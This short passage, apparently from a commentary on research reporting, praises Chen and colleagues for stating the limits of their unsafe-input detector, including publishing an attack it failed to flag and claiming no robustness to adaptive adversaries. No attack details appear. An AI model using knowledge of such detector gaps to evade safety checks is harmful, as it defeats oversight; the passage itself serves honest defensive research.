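A report should also state which kinds of attack its claims do not cover. Chen and colleagues do this well. They publish the attack that their detector failed to flag, do not claim robustness to informed adversaries, and limit their claim to new unsafe inputs that are not adapted to the detector.
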